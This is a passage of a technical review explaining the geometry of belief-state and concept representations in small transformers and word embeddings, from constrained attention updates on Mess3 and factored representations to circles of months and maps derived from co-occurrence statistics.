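A transformer may not be able to apply the update rule directly, because each belief depends on the one before, while an attention head works in parallel and adds up separate contributions from earlier positions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how this restriction affects belief updating in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. They trained one-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3 and examined the residual stream after the attention block and again after the feed-forward block.

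Let π be the belief before any token arrives, *b*(*z*) the belief after reading the single token *z*, and *T* the sum of the token matrices, which describes how the hidden state moves when nobody sees the output. The constrained belief after *d* tokens is

r = π + Σₙ [*b*(z₍d−n₎)*T*ⁿ − π], with *n* running from 0 to *d* − 1

Each term represents what the token *n* places back indicates, on its own, about the current state. Simplex (2025), the research organisation that Shai and Riechers founded, describes the result as the belief of a reader who can only add up contributions from individual positions, without considering the sequence as a whole.

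In Mess3 the formula becomes simpler. Let *q* be the probability of moving to each of the other two states, which was 0.05 in the original experiment. For *q* up to 1/3, we can describe each step as a lottery: with probability 3*q* the process draws a new state at random from all three, and otherwise it keeps the old one. An old token is informative only if no draw has happened since, which has probability (1 − 3*q*)ⁿ. The constrained belief is therefore

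r = π + Σₙ (1 − 3*q*)ⁿ [*b*(z₍d−n₎) − π]

An attention head computes a weighted sum of vectors, and this equation has the same form. The factor (1 − 3*q*)ⁿ corresponds to the attention weight, and the bracket corresponds to the vector that the head moves.

The two kinds of belief differ because the parallel reader cannot take account of what the other tokens have already established. The table shows the probability of the first state when *q* is 0.15 and each state emits its own letter with probability 0.6:

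| Text | Full update | Constrained update |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AA | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| AAA | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| A very long run of As | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| AB | 0.32 | 0.35 |

A fifth A in a row gives the full reader little new information, but the constrained reader gives it as much weight as the first. The constrained reader's beliefs, plotted for all texts, form a different fractal from the true beliefs.

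Piotrowski and colleagues found this second fractal after the attention block. They used PCA, which had no access to the predicted shape, so their result avoids the worry that a probe might create the shape it is trained to detect. The feed-forward block then bent the intermediate fractal into something close to the true belief geometry.

The theory also makes predictions about the network's parts, most of which held:

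- The attention a token receives should shrink by the factor 1 − 3*q* with each further step, whatever the letters are. With *q* at 0.15 the factor is 0.55, and the measured weights were close to this.
- The vectors that attention moves should point in one direction per letter, towards the corners of a triangle. They formed three such clusters.
- Attention weights must sum to one, which the factors in the equation do not, so the lengths of the vectors have to compensate. The first position received unusually strong attention, and its vector was correspondingly short.
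- The initial token vectors should be parallel to the vectors that attention moves. They were, although at the first two positions the sign was wrong, which the researchers could not explain.

A further prediction is that one attention head is not enough when *q* exceeds 1/3, because the factor 1 − 3*q* is then negative and its powers alternate in sign. At *q* = 1/2, for example, the process never stays in the same state, so an A one step back is evidence against the first state. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head cannot produce this alternation. Two heads can produce it if they move vectors in opposite directions, with one handling even distances and the other odd. Single-head transformers did learn a distorted geometry in this range and predicted worse, and adding a second head fixed both problems.

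I would give more weight to the head result and the relations between the parts than to the decay of attention, because the researchers had already noticed the decay when they derived the equations.

The account fits best when each state emits its own letter with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, but the original experiment used 0.85. At the original settings, the constrained formula gives the first state an impossible probability of 1.29 after AA, so attention alone could hardly produce the belief state. The researchers have no equation for what the feed-forward block does, and they studied only one layer.

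Within that range, the analysis partly answers the question about use, because it follows the network's weights from one vector to the next. At each position, a one-layer transformer computes an approximate belief afresh from all the tokens so far, rather than revising a belief token by token. It has no earlier belief to revise, since its attention head reads only the original token vectors.

### Quantum and post-quantum processes

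Riechers and colleagues extended the regression test to processes that no HMM with finitely many states can generate. They trained a transformer and three kinds of recurrent network (a plain one, an LSTM and a GRU) on each of four processes. Besides Mess3, they used Bloch Walk and Moon from the previous section, and FRDN, which a three-level quantum system can generate. Every network had four layers of 64 units and read eight tokens at a time.

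In Bloch Walk, the predictive vector is a point in a disc, and the tokens 0, 1, 2 and 3 push it up, down, right and left. At the centre, each token has a 25 percent chance of coming next. A first 0 moves the point to 0.27 above the centre and raises the chance of another 0 to 26.9 percent. If a 2 follows, the point moves 0.27 to the right and drops to 0.26 below the centre, which makes a 1 more likely than a 0.

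A linear map from the activations recovered the calculated geometry for all four processes in all four kinds of network, and untrained networks gave a poor fit. For the transformers and LSTMs, Riechers and colleagues also compared the angles between predictive vectors on Mess3, Bloch Walk and Moon. The recovered angles matched the true ones with an R² of at least 0.99.

The alternative hypothesis was a classical approximation that remembers only the last three tokens. For Bloch Walk, this approximation has 64 states, the most that a layer of 64 units could represent separately along its own dimensions. It fitted badly throughout training. This is good evidence against a lookup table of recent tokens, but the comparison was uneven because two coordinates are easier to fit than 64. Other classical approximations, such as a moderately large HMM, have not been tested.

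"Quantum" refers only to the mathematics of the most compact generator. The networks ran on ordinary graphics processors and were trained on ordinary strings of tokens. For Bloch Walk, a network has to store only the two coordinates of a point in the disc.

The networks therefore arrived at a smaller description than any HMM offers, but a classical computer can do everything they did. The advantage also depends on texts being unlimited in length. There are only 65,536 Bloch Walk texts of eight tokens, and a very large HMM could reproduce their probabilities exactly. Neural networks of this kind also cannot replace quantum computers, because the number of dimensions they need grows exponentially with the number of quantum bits (qubits). Riechers and colleagues estimate that imitating a 4,000-qubit circuit would take more neurons than there are atoms in the observable universe.

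Bloch Walk shares Mess3's weakness as a test of whether networks keep more information than they need to predict the next token. The difference between the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 gives the height of the point in the disc, and the difference between those of a 2 and a 3 its horizontal position. These probabilities stay close enough to 25 percent that the scores that produce them are almost linear in the two coordinates. Any network that predicts Bloch Walk accurately must therefore have something very like the disc in its final vector.

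FRDN does not have this problem. It has only two tokens, so the next-token prediction is a single number, while the predictive vector takes three numbers to specify. The networks represented the full vector, as they did with Random-Random-XOR. FRDN is still a modest test, because one of its two tokens resets the process completely, and texts of up to eight tokens lead to at most sixteen different vectors.

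## Data made of several parts or several sources

Each process in these experiments had one small set of hidden states, and its beliefs fit into four dimensions or fewer. Ordinary text depends on many hidden conditions at once, such as the topic, the speaker's mood and whether a quotation is still open. If each condition has three possible states, two conditions have 9 joint states, five have 243 and twenty have about 3.5 billion. An exact belief assigns a probability to every joint state, so it would soon need more dimensions than a residual stream has, which is tens of thousands at most.

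The problem is older than language models. Boyen and Koller (2013), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, point out that a process can have a compact description even when the belief about its current state does not. They approximate that belief with a simpler one and show that the resulting errors stay bounded.

### When beliefs about the parts stay separate

Sometimes a reader can track each part on its own and lose nothing. In their 2026 paper on factored representations, Shai and colleagues give the condition, conditional independence: once the reader has seen the token, each part updates by its own rule. In symbols, the matrix for token x is a tensor product,

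T(x) = T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T_N(x)

which means that the probability of a joint move is the product of the probabilities of the separate moves.

Their smallest example has two parts with two states each, which we can call R and S. In one version, a part in R always emits 1, then stays or moves to S with equal probability. A part in S either emits 0 and returns to R, or emits 1 and stays, again with equal probability. A 0 therefore reveals that the part is now in R. The text shows one letter for each pair of symbols: A for 00, B for 01, C for 10 and D for 11. A reader who starts at 50/50 for each part reaches these beliefs after one letter:

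| Letter | Part 1 in R | Part 2 in R | Joint belief (RR, RS, SR, SS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| B | 1 | 1/3 | (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0) |
| C | 1/3 | 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3, 0) |
| D | 1/3 | 1/3 | (1/9, 2/9, 2/9, 4/9) |

Every joint belief here is the product of the two separate beliefs, and it remains a product after each new letter. Multiplying by a product matrix updates the two beliefs separately, and the division in Bayes' rule then rescales them separately. The joint beliefs span all three dimensions of a tetrahedron, but they lie on a curved surface inside it. Two numbers locate any point on that surface, so the reader can use a flat square instead.

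If part *n* has a predictive vector with dₙ entries, the two options need

joint: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1 dimensions

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1) dimensions

A joint representation of five parts with three entries each has 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, and a factored one has 5 × 2 = 10.

The parts may influence one another. For example, the first part's symbol can determine which rule the second part follows, as long as the reader can tell from the token which rule applied. The starting belief must also be a product of separate beliefs about each part, although correlations present at the start generally fade.

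### Five parts in one stream of tokens

Shai and colleagues ran three copies of Mess3 and two of Bloch Walk side by side. Mess3 emits one of three symbols and Bloch Walk one of four, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations. They assigned each combination an arbitrary token and added a marker for the start of a sequence, for a vocabulary of 433. The network received only these tokens, with no indication that each combination token stood for five separate symbols.

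In a four-layer transformer trained on sequences of eight tokens, linear regression recovered the predicted shape for all five parts. This alone doesn't show which geometry the network used, because a linear probe can also read the belief about one part from a joint belief. For each state of that part, the probe adds up the probabilities of all the joint states that include it.

The number of dimensions the activations use distinguishes the factored geometry from the joint one. Accounting for 95 percent of the variance takes 10 dimensions in the factored geometry and about 135 in the joint one. The activations needed about 100 dimensions before training. This number fell below ten early in training and then settled at 11. The residual stream in this network had only 120 dimensions, so it could not have held the joint geometry. A wider network with 480 dimensions is better evidence, because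 it had ample room for the joint geometry and still gave qualitatively similar results. Results were also similar with sequences of 33 and 101 tokens, and in a version where each part's rules depended on the parts before it.

To find each part's subspace, Shai and colleagues varied that part's symbols while holding the other four sequences fixed, subtracted the average, and applied PCA. The dimensions of the five subspaces summed to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12 dimensions. This shows that the subspaces share few directions. Shai and colleagues also take it as a sign that the subspaces are nearly orthogonal (at right angles), but it doesn't establish that, since two lines that meet at ten degrees also span a plane. A separate measure of the angles between subspaces does support near-orthogonality. The overlap dropped markedly for all ten pairs of parts, but only in each part's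 first two principal components, which hold most of the predicted geometry.

The separation of the parts begins in the trained token embeddings, before the first layer. The embeddings have about 12 directions of appreciable size, two for each three-symbol part and three for each four-symbol part.

The output layer may explain some of this. When the parts are independent, a token's probability is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. The softmax function turns such sums back into products. A network can therefore produce all 432 correct probabilities by adding five separate contributions, without representing combinations of symbols. Since the next symbol's probabilities determine the predictive vectors of Mess3 and Bloch Walk, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a network factors information that matters only for later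 predictions.

Recurrent networks, which share the softmax output but have no attention, partly reproduced the result. A plain recurrent network with 32 units per layer needed about 10 dimensions, like the transformer, but one with 64 units needed about 16. LSTMs needed more than 10 even at 32 units. A recurrent network with 256 units had enough room for the joint geometry but still stayed much closer to the factored prediction. The tendency to factor is evidently not specific to transformers, though it was clearest in them.

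### The noisy channel

Shai and colleagues make the stronger claim that transformers have an inductive bias towards factored representations, even when a representation with more dimensions would predict better. They call this the factored world hypothesis. An inductive bias is a tendency of an architecture and its training to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data at least as well. Testing the hypothesis requires data for which factoring loses information.

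They produced such data by passing the tokens through a noisy channel that, with probability ε, replaced each token with a random one. The two-part example shows why this noise makes the reader's beliefs about the parts dependent. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the first letter is A. A genuine A has probability 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.05, and a random A has probability 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05, so the two are equally likely. If the A is genuine, both parts are in R. If it is random, the reader has learned nothing and all four joint states are equally likely. The correct belief is the average of the beliefs in these two cases, (5/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8).

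Each part is then in R with probability 3/4. A reader who tracked the parts separately would multiply these probabilities and put the chance that both are in R at 9/16, but it is 10/16. Separate beliefs about the parts cannot express the fact that finding one in R makes it more likely that the letter was genuine, and therefore that the other part is in R too.

Shai and colleagues trained networks at noise levels from 0 to 50 percent. At every level, the activations first collapsed to roughly ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With up to 5 percent noise, they stayed close to that arrangement. From 10 percent upwards, they gradually spread into more dimensions as the loss kept falling, although even at 50 percent the final arrangement looked more factored than joint. Shai and colleagues conclude that the factored solution acts as an attractor. The networks could evidently learn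 the correlations, but they did so only after learning the factored solution.

The same results also fit a more general explanation, that networks tend to learn simple statistics before complicated ones, whatever the data. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, made copies of a text collection that preserved only interactions among a limited number of tokens at a time. They trained a transformer on the original text and tested it on the copies. For about 20 passes through the data, its loss was similar on all the copies. After about 60 passes, it stopped improving on the copies with only low-order interactions but continued to improve on those with higher-order ones. Barez and colleagues describe similar findings for short word sequences in language models. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks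 learn simple patterns first only because those are the most frequent in natural data.

In the noisy-channel experiment, the behaviour of each separate part is the larger and simpler pattern, and the correlations between parts are a subtle side effect of uncertainty about the token. A network that learned the most useful patterns first would therefore start with a factored representation and expand it later, even without a bias towards parts. Training on a process whose parts look random separately but predict each other well would distinguish the two explanations, because a bias towards parts should still produce a factored stage. The experiment shows a reliable order of learning, and an inductive bias is one possible explanation for it.

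The hypothesis is a conjecture for large language models. Shai and colleagues argue in a footnote that frontier models will be under "extreme pressure" to factor, because they could not otherwise fit much of what they learn into their residual streams. Such models must compress, but they could do so by dropping rare distinctions or merging similar states instead of factoring. It is also unclear whether natural text has parts that are even approximately conditionally independent. An ambiguous word can make beliefs about topic and speaker depend on each other, much as the noisy channel does. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found low-dimensional subspaces for numerical concepts in both small and large models, which is consistent with factoring but does not test it against the alternative of a joint representation. Other researchers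 argue that the representations of large networks are entangled, a debate covered in a later section.

### Mixtures of sources

Parts are all active at once, but a training collection also contains many sources, and only one is active in any given text. A text that begins "Do not make" might come from an instruction manual or an online argument, and the rest of the text depends on which. Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, work out what this implies for belief geometry. A source is ergodic if one long sample eventually shows all its statistics. A mixture of sources is nonergodic because no single text, however long, shows the statistics of the others.

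The hidden states of different sources add up instead of multiplying. Two three-state parts have nine joint states, but two three-state sources have six states between them, with no moves from one group to the other. The reader's belief always has the form

η = (w₁η₁, w₂η₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of the two sources and η₁ and η₂ are the beliefs about the hidden state within each. If the reader is 90 percent sure of the first source and would assign its states probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first three entries are 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. The second source's three entries sum to 0.1.

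This formula produces the cones. The first source's entries form a triangle of beliefs that is full size when w₁ is 1, half size when w₁ is 1/2, and a single point when w₁ is 0. These triangles stack into a three-sided cone with its tip at the origin. As evidence for one source accumulates, the reader's belief moves towards the wide end of that source's cone and towards the tip of the other's.

Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from two versions of Mess3 with different settings. Both versions use the same three tokens, so no single token reveals which version produced it. A linear map from the activations after the third layer recovered the calculated beliefs on new sequences with an R² of about 0.985, against 0.45 for an untrained network. The beliefs have five dimensions and the next-token probabilities have only two, so this network, unlike the one in the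 five-part experiment, represented distinctions that affect only predictions beyond the next token.

Ray and colleagues note that a network could also store this information in five dimensions by keeping both triangles at full size and recording the probabilities of the sources separately. Once the text has made the source clear, only the cone geometry shrinks the other source's triangle to a point. In a PCA of such texts, the activations filled fewer dimensions, which favours the cones, though directly comparing how well the two geometries fit would give stronger evidence. The researchers describe these results as initial, and the clean geometry appeared most readily when they started training from unusually small weights.

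Independent evidence comes from Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on mixtures of loaded dice, of Markov chains (processes in which each token depends only on the one before) and of regression problems. A die has no hidden state to track, so its cone reduces to a line, and the geometry of the whole mixture is a simplex with one corner per die. In each experiment with three sources, activations in the middle layers were close to

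overall average + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + a term for the current token

where θₖ is the typical activation for source *k* after a long text, measured from the average. The weights β closely followed the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives to the three sources.

Yan and colleagues also replaced the part of the activation that encodes the source with a randomly chosen blend, and the network's predictions moved towards those of the same blend of sources. The divergence from the target prediction fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. When they assigned the corners to the wrong sources, the divergence for Markov chains stayed between 0.14 and 0.20. The network's output therefore depends on the position within the triangle.

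The same study includes a case that this description does not fit. The hidden source was one of 16,796 balanced strings of ten bracket pairs, scattered in order among random digits. The network's activations encoded the entire sequence of brackets so far. The number of brackets still open left 58 to 84 percent of the variation in the activations unexplained, while the full sequence left about 3 percent. If every balanced string was equally likely, the number of open brackets and the number of brackets seen so far would determine all future probabilities. The network would then have kept far more information than an optimal predictor needs, contrary to the hypothesis that training leads to the minimal geometry.

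### In-context learning as inference about the source

In-context learning is a model's ability to improve at a task by using the material in its prompt, with its weights fixed. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that this ability follows from the training objective. The loss on a text is the sum of the losses at each position. The lowest possible average loss at position ℓ is the entropy h(ℓ), which is an ideal reader's average uncertainty about that token after reading everything before it. A model that minimises the total average loss must reach h(ℓ) at every position. If the statistics are the same at every position, extra context can never increase an ideal reader's average uncertainty, so h(ℓ + 1) ≤ h(ℓ), and the trained model's average loss must fall or stay level as the text goes on.

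If in-context learning only means that the loss falls as the context grows, this is true almost by definition. The theory is more informative when it predicts how the loss falls. For flips of a single known coin, the loss is flat. For a process that never emits two 1s in a row but is otherwise memoryless, the loss drops once, after the first token. For mixtures of many sources, it declines slowly over many tokens, because the predictor has to infer which source is active.

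Riechers and colleagues tested this with a bag of coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each training sequence came from one coin. If there are very many coins, a model's expected loss on a fair coin is 1 bit before the first flip. After one flip, the model gives the side it has seen a probability of 2/3, and the expected loss rises to 1.08 bits. The loss peaks at about 1.10 bits after two flips and then slowly returns towards 1. Transformers showed the predicted rise and fall. How well a model predicts a fair coin therefore depends on which other coins were in its training data.

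Averaged over all the coins, the loss only falls as the context grows. After ℓ flips it exceeds its eventual minimum by about 1/(2ℓ) nats, so doubling the context halves the excess. This decline is a power law, and researchers have observed the same kind of decline in language models. We can't infer the cause there from the power law alone, because nested grammatical structure can produce one even with a single source.

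Another experiment concerns induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Half the sequences repeated "Mr. Dursley" and half repeated "Mr. Wonka", with filler words in between. The surname is uncertain after the first "Mr." and predictable after every later one. The transformer learned to predict the later surnames abruptly, as language models do when induction heads form. A recurrent network, which cannot form such heads, also improved abruptly and reached almost the same loss as the transformer at every position. How much a good predictor gains from context therefore seems to depend on the data, although the mechanism it uses depends on the architecture.

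Simplex extends the idea to personas. The style of a prompt is evidence about who is writing, and the model continues accordingly. Yan and colleagues examined this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with prompts that listed statements by one of three personas. As the list grew from 0 to 128 statements, the weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95. This resembles Bayesian updating, but nobody can calculate the correct probabilities for such prompts, and the researchers did not intervene on the model.

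The argument from the training objective covers only texts like those in training. As Riechers and colleagues acknowledge, low training loss does not constrain what a model does with contexts that never occur in its training data. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) points out that a typical prompt with worked examples looks quite different from natural text, because it is a string of inputs and outputs joined together.

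Yan and colleagues found that networks can use a different mechanism for new tasks. Networks trained on only a few dice or Markov chains treated an unfamiliar one as a blend of those they knew. Networks trained on many more learned to estimate its statistics directly from the context, using a subspace almost at right angles to the one for familiar sources. Removing the familiar-source subspace eliminated the networks' gain from context on their main training tasks, but only about 12 percent of the gain on new dice and Markov chains. Removing the other subspace eliminated 96 to 100 percent of the gain on the new ones and at most 4 percent on the main tasks. Inference about a known source explains how the networks handle familiar sources but not how they estimate the statistics of new ones, for which Yan and colleagues have no full mechanism.

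## How word statistics produce circles, lines and maps

A second theory starts from counts of how often two words appear near each other in ordinary text, rather than from a process with hidden states, as the theory of belief states does. It concerns concept geometry, the arrangement of a concept's values, such as the twelve months or the places on a map. Karkada and colleagues used it to derive the circle of months, the curve of years and the layout of maps from one assumption about these counts.

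### From word pairs to vectors

The mathematics applies to word embedding models, which are older and much simpler than transformers. The best-known one, word2vec, gives each word one vector. Training slides a window along the text, pulls together the vectors of words that appear in the same window, and pushes apart the vectors of randomly paired words. Word2vec has no attention, so "bank" has the same vector in every sentence.

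Let P(i) be the probability that a randomly chosen word of the text is word *i*, and P(i, j) the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words consists of *i* and *j*. If words were scattered at random, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). The normalised co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from this:

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

M is 0.4 for a pair that appears together 1.5 times as often as expected by chance, 0 for a pair at chance level, and −2 for a pair that never appears together. Near chance level, M is almost the same as pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of P(i, j)/P(i)P(j). The first pair, for example, has a PMI of 0.405. But PMI is minus infinity for pairs that never appear together, while M always stays between −2 and 2.

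Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, showed that a close approximation of word2vec learns vectors whose dot products match M as well as possible. (The dot product is the sum of the products of matching entries.) A vocabulary has far more words than the vectors have dimensions, so the match can't be perfect. The best compromise uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers *v*, one for each word, that multiplication by the matrix only rescales: M*v* = λ*v*. The factor λ is its eigenvalue. The best embedding with *d* dimensions takes the *d* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled to length 1, and gives word *i* the coordinates

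(√λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), …, √λ_d v_d(i))

When training starts from very small weights, the model learns these directions one at a time, in order of eigenvalue. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the first three corresponded roughly to biography, government and geography.

The approximation simplifies word2vec's loss function and its weighting of word pairs, and it uses one set of vectors instead of two. After training on two billion words of Wikipedia, the simplified model solved 65.1 percent of a standard set of analogies, compared with 68.0 percent for word2vec. Vectors fitted directly to the PMI matrix solved only 8.4 percent.

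### Why the months form a circle

Karkada and colleagues assume that how often two months appear together, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them. January and February should then appear together as often, relative to chance, as November and December. The researchers call this property translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves the measure unchanged.

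The four seasons make a version small enough to solve by hand. Suppose each season's name appears near itself more often than chance, near its neighbours at chance level, and near the opposite season less often:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Summer | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The matrix is circulant, meaning each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. Multiplying it by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (2, 0, −2, 0), so this list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) is another eigenvector with eigenvalue 2, and the remaining two eigenvalues are 0. The recipe above then puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), so the seasons lie in order around a circle.

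For the months, let C(d) be the matrix entry for two months *d* apart, and multiply the matrix by the wave cos(2π*km*/12), where *m* is the month and *k* is a whole number. The result for month *m* is

Σ C(d) cos(2πk(m + d)/12) = cos(2πkm/12) Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12) − sin(2πkm/12) Σ C(d) sin(2πkd/12)

where each sum runs over all twelve intervals. The last sum is zero, because the terms for *d* months ahead and *d* months back cancel. What remains is the original wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector and the constant, Σ C(d) cos(2π*kd*/12), is its eigenvalue. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. Using the two waves as coordinates therefore places the months on a circle, which they go round once if *k* is 1 and twice if *k* is 2.

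The size of each circle depends on how co-occurrence falls off with the interval. In Wikipedia it falls roughly exponentially. If we give the year a length of 2 and let σ be the distance over which co-occurrence shrinks by a factor of *e*, the variance along each axis of the *n*th circle is

a_n² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)

With σ = 1, or half a year, the first three values are 0.184, 0.049 and 0.022. The second circle has about 27 percent of the first one's variance and the third about 12 percent. The formula holds for many closely spaced dates, and for exactly twelve months the figures are 29 and 15 percent. In either case, the once-a-year circle accounts for about 60 percent of the total variance, so PCA finds it first.

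The second circle explains why the months look flat and round from above but wavy from the side. If a point on the main circle has coordinates *x* = cos θ and *y* = sin θ, the next component is cos 2θ, which equals *x*² − *y*², the equation of a saddle. The months run around the saddle's edge, which is shaped like the rim of a Pringles crisp, and rise and dip twice a year.

### Lines, ripples and maps

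Years do not wrap around, so their matrix is not circulant. Karkada and colleagues show that the eigenvectors are still waves, but the two ends of the sequence change the wavelengths, and the waves no longer come in equal pairs. With σ = 1, the first component rises steadily across most of the period and the second has a single hump in the middle, so plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe. The second component has 43 percent as much variance as the first, and the third has 20 percent. These smaller, faster waves appear as "ripples" when researchers plot more dimensions.

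The curve has to bend because co-occurrence levels off. When the vectors reproduce the matrix exactly, the squared distance between two years is 2C(0) − 2C(interval). Once the interval is long enough for C to be near zero, lengthening it further barely increases the distance. On a straight line, doubling the interval would double the distance, so the curve has to keep bending into new dimensions.

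A linear probe can still read the year from these bent curves, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. With σ = 1, the first component alone explains 95 percent of the variation in dates, and adding the third raises this to 99 percent. Karkada and colleagues also prove a bound for evenly spaced points on a periodic D-dimensional grid. If slower waves have larger eigenvalues, the squared error of the best probe on the first *r* components shrinks at least as fast as *r* to the power −1/D. Probes on Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020 followed the predicted rate.

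Maps are the two-dimensional case. If how often two places co-occur depends on the distance between them, the leading components vary slowly across the map, and a probe can combine them into latitude and longitude. The 48 contiguous US states are too unevenly spaced for a formula, so Karkada and colleagues computed the eigenvectors numerically. The leading patterns resembled those in Wikipedia embeddings and in two Google models, the text embedding model EmbeddingGemma and the language model Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers had to skip the first component, which separated states whose names take two tokens, such as West Virginia, from the others.

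*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) had already decoded such coordinates from large language models. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that fixed word vectors also predict the coordinates of places and the years historical figures died. This finding bears on whether a decodable map is evidence of a world model, which is discussed later.

### How well real text fits the theory

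Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. They calculated embeddings from the eigenvectors of the full matrix, without running word2vec. Their close match for months and years therefore tests whether real text is symmetric enough for the theory. The link to training depends on the earlier result about word2vec.

The departures from symmetry also reflect how words are used. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers in unusual detail. "May" is off the circle of months because it is also a verb. In Gemma 2 2B, "May" is out of place throughout the layers when it appears alone, but in the prompt "The month of the year is May" the distortion fades from layer to layer. A theory that gives each word one fixed vector cannot describe this correction.

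Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the analysis of months on a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. Replacing each entry of the month matrix with the average for its interval still preserved 87 percent of the variation. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and calculated positions of the months was 0.96, compared with 0.35 with shuffled month labels.

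They also extended the theory to other symmetries. In 371 chorales by Bach, the statistics of the 24 major and minor chords stay roughly the same when all chords move up by the same interval or major and minor swap places in a mirror image. The theory therefore predicts interleaved circles of major and minor chords, and the chord embeddings matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.98. For stars and other celestial objects, the relevant symmetry is rotation of the sky. Spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalents of sine and cosine waves, come in groups of three, five, seven and so on. Storan and colleagues found these groups in the expected order in the activations of five of the seven language models they tested. Word counts from four astronomy books placed the objects much less accurately, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55.

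A circle in a language model is only weak evidence that word counts produced it, because any process that makes the similarity of two months depend only on the interval between them leads to the same sines and cosines. The relative sizes of the circles are a more specific prediction, and Karkada and colleagues report that these agree with the data. Their predictions of absolute size are usually wrong, which they attribute to the simplifying assumption that M has no negative eigenvalues, when in Wikipedia about half are negative. A more direct test would be to change the word counts and check whether the geometry changes.

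### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues ran this test on word embeddings. They describe it as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but in practice they set every matrix entry that links two months to zero, the value for unrelated words. They then calculated 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between them closely approximated the original values of the deleted entries.

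This is surprising, because the derivation of the circle used only those entries. The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose word *i* has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time *t* is P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)], where *g* is largest at zero. If two words are independent once we know the time of year, averaging over the year gives

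P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K depends only on the difference between their favourite times. The symmetry is now a consequence of a hidden variable, the time of year, and it applies to every seasonal word.

The eigenvalue of the once-a-year wave grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting the 144 entries that link months to months changes the matrix by a fixed amount, so with enough seasonal words it barely affects the leading eigenvectors. January and February stay close together because they have similar relations to all the other words.

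In a smaller test, Karkada and colleagues kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again setting the month-to-month entries to zero. The seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not.

The circle survives partly because the embedding has too few dimensions to reproduce the whole matrix. In the idealised theory, an embedding with enough dimensions would reproduce the deleted entries as zeros. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen to a language model trained on text without these sentences. The explanation predicts that its circle would survive as well, so this kind of deletion is a poor test of whether word counts cause the circle. Removing the seasonal pattern from the whole vocabulary would be a better test.

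### Analogies and hierarchies

Word embeddings are best known for analogies. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen". In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025) explain this in a similar way, but they describe words by yes-or-no attributes instead of a position in the year. They assume that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently, so the effects of different attributes multiply.

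Suppose the attributes are royalty and gender. Two words that share a value for an attribute co-occur 1.5 times as often because of it, and two words that differ co-occur half as often. King and queen then appear together at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times the chance rate, and king and woman at 0.25 times. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, so each attribute gets its own direction. Apart from a constant that is the same for all pairs, the following vectors reproduce the logarithms:

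| Word | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| King | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Queen | 0.74 | −0.74 |
| Man | −0.74 | 0.74 |
| Woman | −0.74 | −0.74 |

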